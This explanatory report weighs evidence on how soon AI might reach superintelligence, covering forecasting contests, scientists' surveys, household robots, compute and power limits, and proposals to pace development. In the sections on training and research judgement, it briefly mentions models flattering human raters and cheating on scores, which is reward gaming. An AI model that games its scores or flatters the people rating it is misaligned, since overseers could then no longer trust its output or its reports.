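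In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run huge clusters of chips. He expects this to make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". He suspects that researchers who expect AI to outdo them at their own jobs are judging by how fast it has improved at engineering.

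### Why some skills are easier to train than others

Reinforcement learning works best when scoring an attempt is quick and cheap and the score measures what people want. A program that checks proofs meets all these conditions. Software tests are quick and cheap too, but METR found in March that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass them. Business strategy meets none of these conditions, since a company may wait five years to learn whether an acquisition was wise, and even then it may not be able to tell a good decision from a lucky one.

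Matters of taste are hard to train for another reason. Developers can ask readers which of two essays they prefer and train a model on the answers. But this also rewards flattery and stylistic tricks that readers don't notice, so the scores can keep rising after the essays stop improving.

Some knowledge comes only from doing the work. *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of the "AI 2027" scenario, gives the example of Waymo, a driverless-car company that rented a car park in San Francisco for its idle cars. In the middle of the night the cars crowded in and honked incessantly at one another beside two blocks of flats. Apparently nobody on the development team had foreseen this, although the project was about 20 years old. Organisations encounter many similar surprises, and much of what their staff know about them is not written down.

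The same analysis notes that "AI 2027" leaves almost no time for this kind of learning. In that scenario, AI has to become superhuman at biology with little help from biologists, and at strategy without much chance to run a business. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that is hardest to formalise, which falls between the tasks they can specify well enough to hand over.

Slow experiments limit what a superintelligence could discover more than they limit whether one could exist. An AI would be a better biologist than any human if it chose experiments and interpreted results better, even if it still needed experiments to find a new drug, as the best human biologist does. Sceptics therefore have to argue that AI cannot learn these skills without taking part in a great many experiments. People learn them in a decade or two, mostly from the work of a few laboratories, so an AI that learned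 as efficiently as a person would not need an enormous amount of data, but today's models learn much less efficiently.

### How long the last step might take

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a post on LessWrong, puts numbers on the objection by adapting the AI Futures Project's model. In this version, AI researchers test ideas in small experiments and run the best one at full scale. Only part of the gain survives the move to full scale, and only part of what survives improves the thing people care about, such as the quality of the finished model.

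AI can learn fairly easily which improvements will hold up at scale, because a large training run clearly shows whether they do. Learning which improvements are worth having is harder, because it takes real-world tests and somebody has to notice when a model has found a way to cheat on the score.

The AI Futures Project assumes that AI's research judgement improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If ability follows the usual bell curve, someone three standard deviations above average is better than about 99.9 percent of people. ronbodkin keeps this rate for judging what will work at scale but assumes only half a standard deviation for judging what is worth having. Under these assumptions, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029, or in June 2027 if both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate.

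So even if the hardest skill improves at a sixth of the speed, superintelligence arrives only 20 months later, because the rest of the research keeps accelerating. Either way, it arrives in less than three years. The short forecasts could apparently still be right even if the skills that are hard to score improve much more slowly.

The figure of half a standard deviation is an assumption, though, and ronbodkin also quotes a stronger objection than slow learning. The writer Tom Reed argues that for most fields outside coding, the data needed for superintelligence will become available only once companies have deployed AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, the length of the delay depends on how fast hospitals, banks and factories adopt AI, which better AI research does little to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades.

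### How the short-forecast side replies

One reply is that judgement carries over from one field to another. *When Decades Become Days* cites Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who argues that large coding projects already require fuzzy skills, such as deciding how to approach a problem and noticing when the approach isn't working. A model that learns these skills for programming could then use them in jobs unrelated to software. As a precedent, Patel cites reasoning models, which developers first built to solve high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and which turned out to be useful in many other fields.

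The precedent is good, but being useful in a field is a long way from beating its experts. Models also became far better at coding between 2025 and November 2026, but they still could not design a single test that METR's staff found useful. If fuzzy skills carry over from coding, they had not carried over far by then, even to a neighbouring part of computer science.

Kokotajlo relies more on the fast-learning systems that he expects automated researchers to build. Copies of such a system could pool what they learn, an advantage no human trainee has. A thousand copies that each spent a month in a different hospital would together gain more than 80 years of experience. Someone would first have to invent the learning method, and the hospitals would have to let the copies in, but if the approach worked, it would answer most of the objection.

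Simulation could replace some of the experience. invertedpassion thinks the industry that sells practice environments to AI companies could grow tenfold, to $100 billion, in a few years. But in such an environment, an AI can learn only what the designers thought to include. Waymo could have simulated a full car park at midnight, but nobody knew there was a reason to. invertedpassion expects this industry to speed up self-improvement, but still thinks that whatever people end up calling superintelligence will probably be uneven.

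AI companies can also learn from how customers use their models. Two studies from November suggest that this gives them a lot of data, but the least about the work their models most need to learn. Anthropic's research institute analysed 207,049 research sessions with Claude and found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and not on the problems they call hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

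The OpenAI study also found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task took more scientific expertise. This is better news for the companies, because those messages contain expert corrections, which are hard to get any other way. But a correction shows only what the scientist thought of the answer. Testing a hypothesis in a laboratory takes months, and the scientist may never tell the chatbot the result.

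### From proofs to forecasts

If the argument about scoring is right, AI should be furthest ahead where checking is easiest, and it is. Its most striking results are in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Such a proof is valuable even if it is too long for anyone to read. A company merger plan that long would be worthless, because nobody could tell whether it was any good.

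Forecasting world events is a harder test. It takes judgement about messy and incomplete evidence, and the answer arrives weeks or months later. But every question eventually has an answer, so forecasts can be scored exactly. Developers can also train a model on old questions, provided it has not already been exposed to the outcomes.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores. Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative number means the bots lost.

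| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 93 percent of the time. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have been misleading, because the bots seemed to be falling further behind until mid-2025 but had nearly caught up a year later.

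Other comparisons have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In 2025, de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He has been working with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the subject, but his new view also required him to reverse a published opinion.

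These results support the view that judgement carries over to other fields, since forecasting looks little like coding, but they don't show that bots are better than top experts. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten. With 274 bots in the contest, there were many chances for one to finish first by luck, and none did, which suggests that the best people were still better. Their lead is shrinking, however, as professionals had taken nine of the top ten places in the spring.

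### What scientists say is holding them up

Laboratory science is harder to check than either. The fullest evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The study surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

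About 41 percent of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall adds that about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. AI seems to be producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them.

Checking also uses up some of the time AI saves. Nearly nine in ten of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it verifying AI's output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. Codreanu told Hall that the burden depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Gamble (2026) explains in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that checking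 the output in the physical sciences means running the experiment.

Discovery can speed up even as the backlog of hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments a year and one in ten succeeds. If AI raises its supply of ideas from 20 a year to 200, and the new ones are as good as the old, about 20 of them would work. Most of the ideas would go untested, but the laboratory could choose the most promising 20. Perfect choices would raise its successes from two a year to 20. To get beyond that, it would have to run more experiments or design experiments that answer more than one question. Codreanu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, so nobody knows whether laboratories benefit much from the extra choice. However, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

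Robots could run more of the experiments, but current ones can handle only a few kinds, mostly in chemistry, according to James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who works on automated laboratories. He told Hall that work with animals is much harder to automate.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users of AI, and it recorded their impressions of backlogs rather than counts. It also measured the effects of using 2026's AI, which is weaker than an AI that excels at all AI research would be. Even so, the answers fit the long-forecast side's account of where progress slows down. They are better evidence about how quickly superintelligence would transform medicine than about when it will exist.

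### Robots that make beds

Household chores show whether a company can simply buy the experience it lacks, because robots learn them from data that no laboratory had. The chores themselves are not really part of superintelligence, which concerns cognitive tasks.

In September the California company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. According to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot got no credit for finishing part of a task, so it had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys on the floor. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety.

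Figure compared two versions of its model that had the same design and had trained on the same examples of the three chores, collected in other places. One had first trained on a huge collection of recordings of people's everyday activities. It succeeded in 56 percent of trials, and the other in 9 percent. Since the recordings were the only difference, they almost certainly caused the improvement.

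Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that Figure plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, and that the test came about a month into that plan. 华尔街见闻 reports that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, the equivalent of 2,100 people filming around the clock.

In Figure's own test, robots failed at nearly half their chores, which is too often to be much use at home. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between these demonstrations and dependable housework. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* said in August that wide adoption would take years.

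The result still supports both sides of the argument. The long-forecast side is right that data from outside the laboratory can be essential, because without it the robots were nearly helpless in an unfamiliar house. But a company with enough money got the data quickly, and a billion dollars is about half a percent of what Google planned to spend in 2026 on data centres and related equipment. Where people can record the work, the need for outside data is a reason to expect a delay of months or a few years, not decades. Office work is harder to record than it sounds, because a camera can show how someone makes a bed but not most of the thinking behind a manager's decision to close a factory.

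### What to look for in 2027

Further AI progress in mathematics and coding will do little to settle this dispute, because both sides expect it. AI's performance on work that is harder to score would be more informative.

| Evidence | Result that favours a quick last step | Result that favours a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Bots beat the professional team by a clear margin, and single bots lead the rankings | The teams stay level and the best people stay on top |
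| Designing tests of AI | METR finds many of the models' tests useful | METR still finds few or none useful, while coding scores soar |
| Household robots | Robots do unfamiliar chores without practising them first | Each new chore needs its own set of examples |
| Laboratory science | More experiments succeed because AI chooses them better | Backlogs grow and success rates barely change |

The forecasting result would also test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines will never be much better than people at predicting political events. If the teams are still performing equally well at the end of 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that there is little room to improve on the best human forecasters. But people and AI could both be near the limit of what anyone can predict, so a tie would not be evidence against superintelligence in general.

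If a company automates most of its AI research in 2027 and its models' judgement in other fields then improves no faster than before, the fifth premise would be in serious doubt. If no company automates that much of its research, the results will show only how well skills carry over at the present pace, and Kokotajlo could fairly reply that his prediction was about what happens after automation.

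Rapid progress in fields where AI companies had hired thousands of experts to teach their models would be the hardest outcome to interpret. The short forecasts might then be right about the date, even though their critics were right that AI research alone was not enough. AI would overtake people one profession at a time, beginning with those whose work is easiest to record and score.

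## Whether chips, power, money and deliberate restraint will slow progress

However AI learns the remaining professions, companies will need more chips and electricity to teach it. The total computing power used to train and run AI is tripling each year, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide that Benjamin Todd wrote for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. OpenAI's staff also grew tenfold, from about 300 in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to about 300,000.

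Growth like this must eventually slow, and Todd thinks it will probably start to after 2028. That is just before the three-year forecasts end and well before the six- or seven-year ones do, so a slowdown would weaken the later forecasts most.

Suppose AI improves at its present pace until the end of 2028 and at half that pace afterwards. If superintelligence takes three more years of progress at today's pace, it arrives at the end of 2030, one year later than it would have without the slowdown. If it takes six, it arrives at the end of 2036, four years later than it would have. Two forecasters who differ by three years about how much progress is needed would then differ by six years about the date.

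### Which limit comes first

| Input | Now or soon | Later, by Todd's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI | Triples every year | Grows about 1.5-fold a year from 2029, if chip-making machines are the limit |
| AI's share of the most advanced chip production | About half | Can double only once more |
| AI chips' share of US electricity | 4 percent or more by 2028, at current chip sales | 40 percent or more by 2030, after another tenfold increase |
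| Cost of the largest computing clusters | Tens of billions of dollars | Trillions, for another hundredfold increase |
| Research staff | Doubles every one to three years | Grows more slowly from the early 2030s |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently its most advanced factories mostly made phone chips, so it could increase AI production quickly by switching capacity. Once all of that capacity goes to AI chips, further growth depends on new factories. Those need lithography machines, which print the circuits, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced ones. Todd thinks that ASML, at full capacity, might support only 20 percent annual growth in chip production from 2029. If each chip also gets 30 percent better every year, computing power grows by a little over half each year instead of tripling.

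The spare capacity could run out before then. Chips are improving by 30 percent a year, so tripling computing power every year takes about 2.3 times as many chips as the year before. At that rate, AI chips would take up the other half of TSMC's advanced production in about a year, unless TSMC expands quickly.

The quick growth in computing power used for reinforcement learning is also ending. In 2024 it was a tiny fraction of the computing power used for training. It is now more than half, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the total.

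Money looks less scarce than it did. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, more than expert forecasters had expected by December. Schmidt told the Abundance Summit that each gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion, so 100 gigawatts would cost $5 trillion. He thought American investors could raise that over five years, which comes to a trillion dollars a year, about five times what Google planned to spend in 2026. If AI revenue keeps tripling each year, it will pass a trillion dollars a year in the second half of 2028.

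But revenue will keep tripling only if AI keeps getting more useful, and investors can change their minds much faster than anyone can build a data centre. According to a headline carried in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026), the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost about $1.8 trillion in early November 2026 after votes on data centres. Headlines tend to name only one of several causes when markets fall. Still, if chips, power or planning permission fell short of investors' expectations, money could quickly become scarce too.

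### Schmidt's 92 gigawatts

Schmidt thinks electricity will run short first. In March 2026 he said America faced an estimated shortage of 92 gigawatts between then and 2030, equal to the output of about 60 nuclear plants, and was building "zero or one" such plants, according to The Singju Post.

Eight months earlier, in July 2025, Schmidt had used the same number for the extra power the United States would need, not for a shortage. *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* (Smith, 2025), published in Fortune, quotes him saying the country was "expected to need another 92 gigawatts". If it needs 92 gigawatts and builds 60, it is short by 32. Schmidt did not say who made the estimate, and he has an interest in people worrying about a shortage because he has started a data centre company.

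Schmidt's figure of 92 gigawatts is high but believable as an estimate of demand. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average, so 92 gigawatts running all the time would be about a fifth of today's consumption. That falls between Todd's 4 percent for 2028 and his 40 percent for a further tenfold increase. But Schmidt also said in the same conversation that data centres will use 10 percent of American electricity. Both figures can be right only if the data centres leave much of their capacity idle, or if the 10 percent refers to an earlier year. The 92 gigawatts is unsupported as an estimate of a shortage, because it leaves out whatever power companies will build.

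The price of electricity is unlikely to stop anyone from building data centres. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, a gigawatt of continuous power costs about $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. Tripling the price would add $7 billion over that period to the cost of a data centre that takes $50 billion to build and equip. Todd also says AI companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for power. Getting new power plants built quickly is harder, since they need permits and skilled workers.

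Schmidt may well be right that power is the tighter limit for American companies over the next two years, but chips look harder to get round for the world as a whole. A company that cannot find power in Virginia can look for it in Texas or abroad, but no other supplier can replace ASML's machines. Enough money might ease even that limit. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment in the past five years, and Todd expects it could spend far more if AI were earning trillions.

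### Why a miss by 2030 could mean a longer wait

Todd argues from these limits that the chance of a breakthrough is concentrated in the next few years, when companies are adding chips and researchers fastest. If AI can do much of the research before growth slows, it will make up for the shortage of human researchers and earn the money for more chips; otherwise, each further step will take longer. Todd thinks progress that now takes two years would take three to five if only growth in computing power slowed, and five to seven if growth in research staff also slowed dramatically. He expects to know between 2028 and 2032 whether AI has taken on enough of the research to avoid this slowdown.

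He very roughly estimates a 40 percent chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years, a 30 percent chance that this will happen later but before 2036, and a 30 percent chance of everything else, including a wait of decades. He adds that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. They are odds for transformative AI, which might come somewhat before superintelligence.

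The yearly chance of a breakthrough falls less after 2029 than the argument implies. If the fast scenario covers the years to the end of 2029, its 40 percent probability works out at about 15 percent a year. Half of the remaining 60 percent is for 2030 to 2035, so someone who reaches 2030 without a breakthrough would see an even chance of one in those six years, or about 11 percent a year. The median would then be the end of 2035. If the chance had stayed at 15 percent a year, the median would have been early 2034, less than two years sooner.

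A miss is more serious because the other half of the remaining probability lies after 2035 and has no end date. Todd thinks the world could look fairly normal for decades if AI stays poor at long, ill-defined work and the economy cannot supply enough computing power to change that. For anyone who agrees with him, 2030 is a real test of the short forecasts. A forecaster who is still saying "three years" by then will need a new reason, because the growth in chips that supported the original forecast will probably be over.

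### How little computing power the new models took

The best evidence against this argument came from Anthropic on 4 December 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the same day that a large part of models' recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

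By Todd's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year. At that rate, a leading model three years after GPT-4's 2023 release would take more than 10²⁷ operations. Most of this year's Claude models therefore took less than a tenth of what the trend would suggest.

Todd expects that by about 2028 companies will be able to train a model with around 2 × 10²⁸ operations, 200 times Kaplan's figure. Even if supply stopped growing that year, a company could still make its training runs much larger than they are now.

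How badly a chip shortage would slow progress depends on how much of that progress comes from algorithms. Todd's growth rates, fourfold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, imply that algorithms account for about 44 percent of progress. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60 or 80 percent. The table shows how long two years of progress at today's pace would take if growth in training compute fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year.

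| Algorithms' share of progress | Algorithms keep improving at the same rate | Algorithms improve a third more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 44 percent | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 60 percent | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |

The last column matters because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. If a company tests 200 ideas, each at 1 percent of full size, the search takes twice as much computing power as the final training run. A small final run can therefore depend on a very large research budget, and McCandlish himself says that computing power is still an important foundation of AI research. Greenblatt's formula implies a slowdown of roughly a third in the long run if research staff keep growing at their recent rate and the supply of computing power grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

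Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the slowdown Todd describes would be milder but would still happen. If AI takes over the research, algorithms could improve faster even after chip growth slows. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks AI's work on algorithms may speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow.

The evidence has gaps. Kaplan's figure covers "most" models, and someone replying to backslashN pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The figure also covers only one company, Anthropic, which McCandlish believes trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do, though he cannot see their figures.

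The effects of algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate. Many methods help large models most, so part of the gain credited to algorithms depends on having more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure their progress every few months and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the measurements much. He wants the companies to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

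### Proposals to go more slowly

People could also slow AI down on purpose. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His first reason was how fast AI had advanced since roughly the summer.

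At the end of November, Amodei (2026) published a detailed proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

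Anthropic has begun with an experimental 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delays to cost it much.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) both estimate the effects of waiting periods. Their rough agreement is unsurprising because both use the AI Futures Project's model, although Lifland's last milestone is top-expert-dominating AI and Gould and Bostock's is superintelligence. Lifland's longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in the models, which he calls a generous assumption.

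| Measure | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
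| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Lifland estimates that a six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they have, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

A four-month delay matters to someone who expects superintelligence in 2027. With the delay, superintelligence arrives before 2028 only if it would otherwise have arrived before September 2027. For a forecast of 2029 or 2032, four months is well within the margin of error.

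Amodei's critics attack his proposals from opposite sides. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China.

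A slowdown on that scale would push back every date in the dispute, but governments would need a way to check that companies were obeying. Many proposals rely on counting chips or operations, and Kaplan's figures make that harder. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations would miss most of this year's Claude models, which is why Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. backslashN sees a worse problem for international agreements. One proposed agreement, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because it assumes inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If powerful models need fewer chips than people thought, clusters too small to attract inspectors might be big enough to use those algorithms.

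Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and falls as models improve. Companies would agree on a level and promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers this much better than counting computing operations, because more efficient use of computing power explains a lot of the recent acceleration. The delay would end when the safety work succeeded, not on a set date, so it could last for years. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and keep making its models more capable. Kaplan likes the idea of a shared measure but sees three drawbacks in using loss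 as a limit.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they made their forecast for 2027, and Todd gives his odds "absent a major pause". To forecast what will actually happen, a reader also has to account for the chance of a slowdown and its likely effect.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by a certain date if nobody slows down, and a 10 percent chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10, or 38 percent. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore publish different forecasts because only one has included the chance that politics will slow development.

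Even this calculation is too simple, because governments and companies are most likely to act when AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Restraint therefore lowers the shortest forecasts by more than its average probability suggests. Suppose they would step in 40 percent of the time if superintelligence were on course to arrive by the date, and 5 percent of the time otherwise, and that stepping in always delays it past the date. The overall chance of a slowdown is 22.5 percent, but the chance of superintelligence by the date falls from 50 percent to 30. It would fall only to about 39 percent if a slowdown were equally likely however fast AI was advancing.

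An unconditional forecast also has to account for events not intended as AI policy. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25 percent. Todd thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and stop the supply of AI chips, although research could continue for a while on the chips already installed.

If superintelligence arrives later than forecast, a slowdown can explain only about as much of the gap as the time it added. If Lifland's estimates are right, Anthropic's present measures add a few weeks and a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add less than half a year, so neither could explain a forecast that missed by two years.

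## How well earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasts of superintelligence made since 2025 have not yet reached their dates, so for now we can only judge the forecasters by their predictions about smaller, nearer-term developments. Over the past year and a half, most forecasters underestimated progress.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared AI's actual progress with the expectations of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly.

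He made his own formal forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026, 97 percent in 2030 | 40 percent at the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
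| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average for every group | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Yearly revenue of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Todd: $225 billion for frontier AI | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

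Three of the five outcomes Todd forecast fell within his range or seem on course to. The other two, on mathematics and programming, were far above it. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also added percentage points to scores when he should have multiplied them. When a score is low and progress is steady, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

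He scored several of these questions before their deadlines, which biases the results towards finding that forecasts were too low, because a forecast can't be proved too high until its deadline. Todd suspects that his revenue forecast was too high, but its deadline is the end of December. The gap on FrontierMath is so large that the early scoring hardly matters.

Forecasts for 2025 alone look much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of expected AI scores on several tests at the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and AI scored 40.7. Forecasts were too low for simple computer tasks (60 percent against an actual 72.6) and, by 20 points, for Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Whether "almost everyone" was too slow depends partly on which forecasters are counted. When Todd joined his panel, he expected a lower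 FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 than this survey's median respondent had expected by the end of 2025.

Hardly anyone predicted how soon AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem, for example a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did it in September 2026. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and notes that Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy". This is Schmidt's best result, and it came on a question with a clear answer, but his dates for AGI and superintelligence have not been tested.

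### Amodei's 90 percent

Todd's rule of thumb is that if company leaders said something would happen in six months, it was sensible to expect it in six to 18 months.

The best-known case is Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction of when AI would be writing 90 percent of code. "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said, adding that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. In the caption above Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025), the "may" was missing and the prediction was that AI would write all code within a year.

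Amodei's prediction was wrong if he meant all the code in the world. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that it had not come true six months after he made it. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F.

On a more charitable reading, Amodei's prediction was about Anthropic. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" inside the company, then qualified this to "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI wrote about 90 percent of the finished code on a minority of teams and roughly 50 percent across the company. It forecast that the whole company would reach 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to 15 months after Amodei made the prediction.

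That range fits inside Todd's six to 18 months. Anthropic's statement that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the company's code also fits, since it came in August 2026, 17 months after the prediction, although a large majority could mean 80 percent rather than 90. Todd's rule therefore probably holds on the more generous reading of the prediction. On the other reading, which covers all the world's code, the rule fails unless AI was writing 90 percent of that code by September 2026, and nobody has shown that.

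Redwood Research reads Amodei's words as giving the event about a 65 percent chance of happening within six months. Events with that probability fail to happen about a third of the time, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. His claim that the prediction had come true is more worrying, because people who trust a leader's generous assessment of his own forecasts will overestimate his accuracy.

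AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned scorecard, counts the 90 percent prediction as a plain miss. Of the 11 famous forecasts it tracks, it had settled five by September 2026, and only the forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other misses were Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

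A score of one in five sounds much worse than Todd's "only a little" too optimistic, partly because the scorecard counts only predictions that came true on time, while Todd considers how late they were. A prediction that comes true a year late is a failure on the scorecard but a near miss by Todd's measure. The scorecard also covers the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

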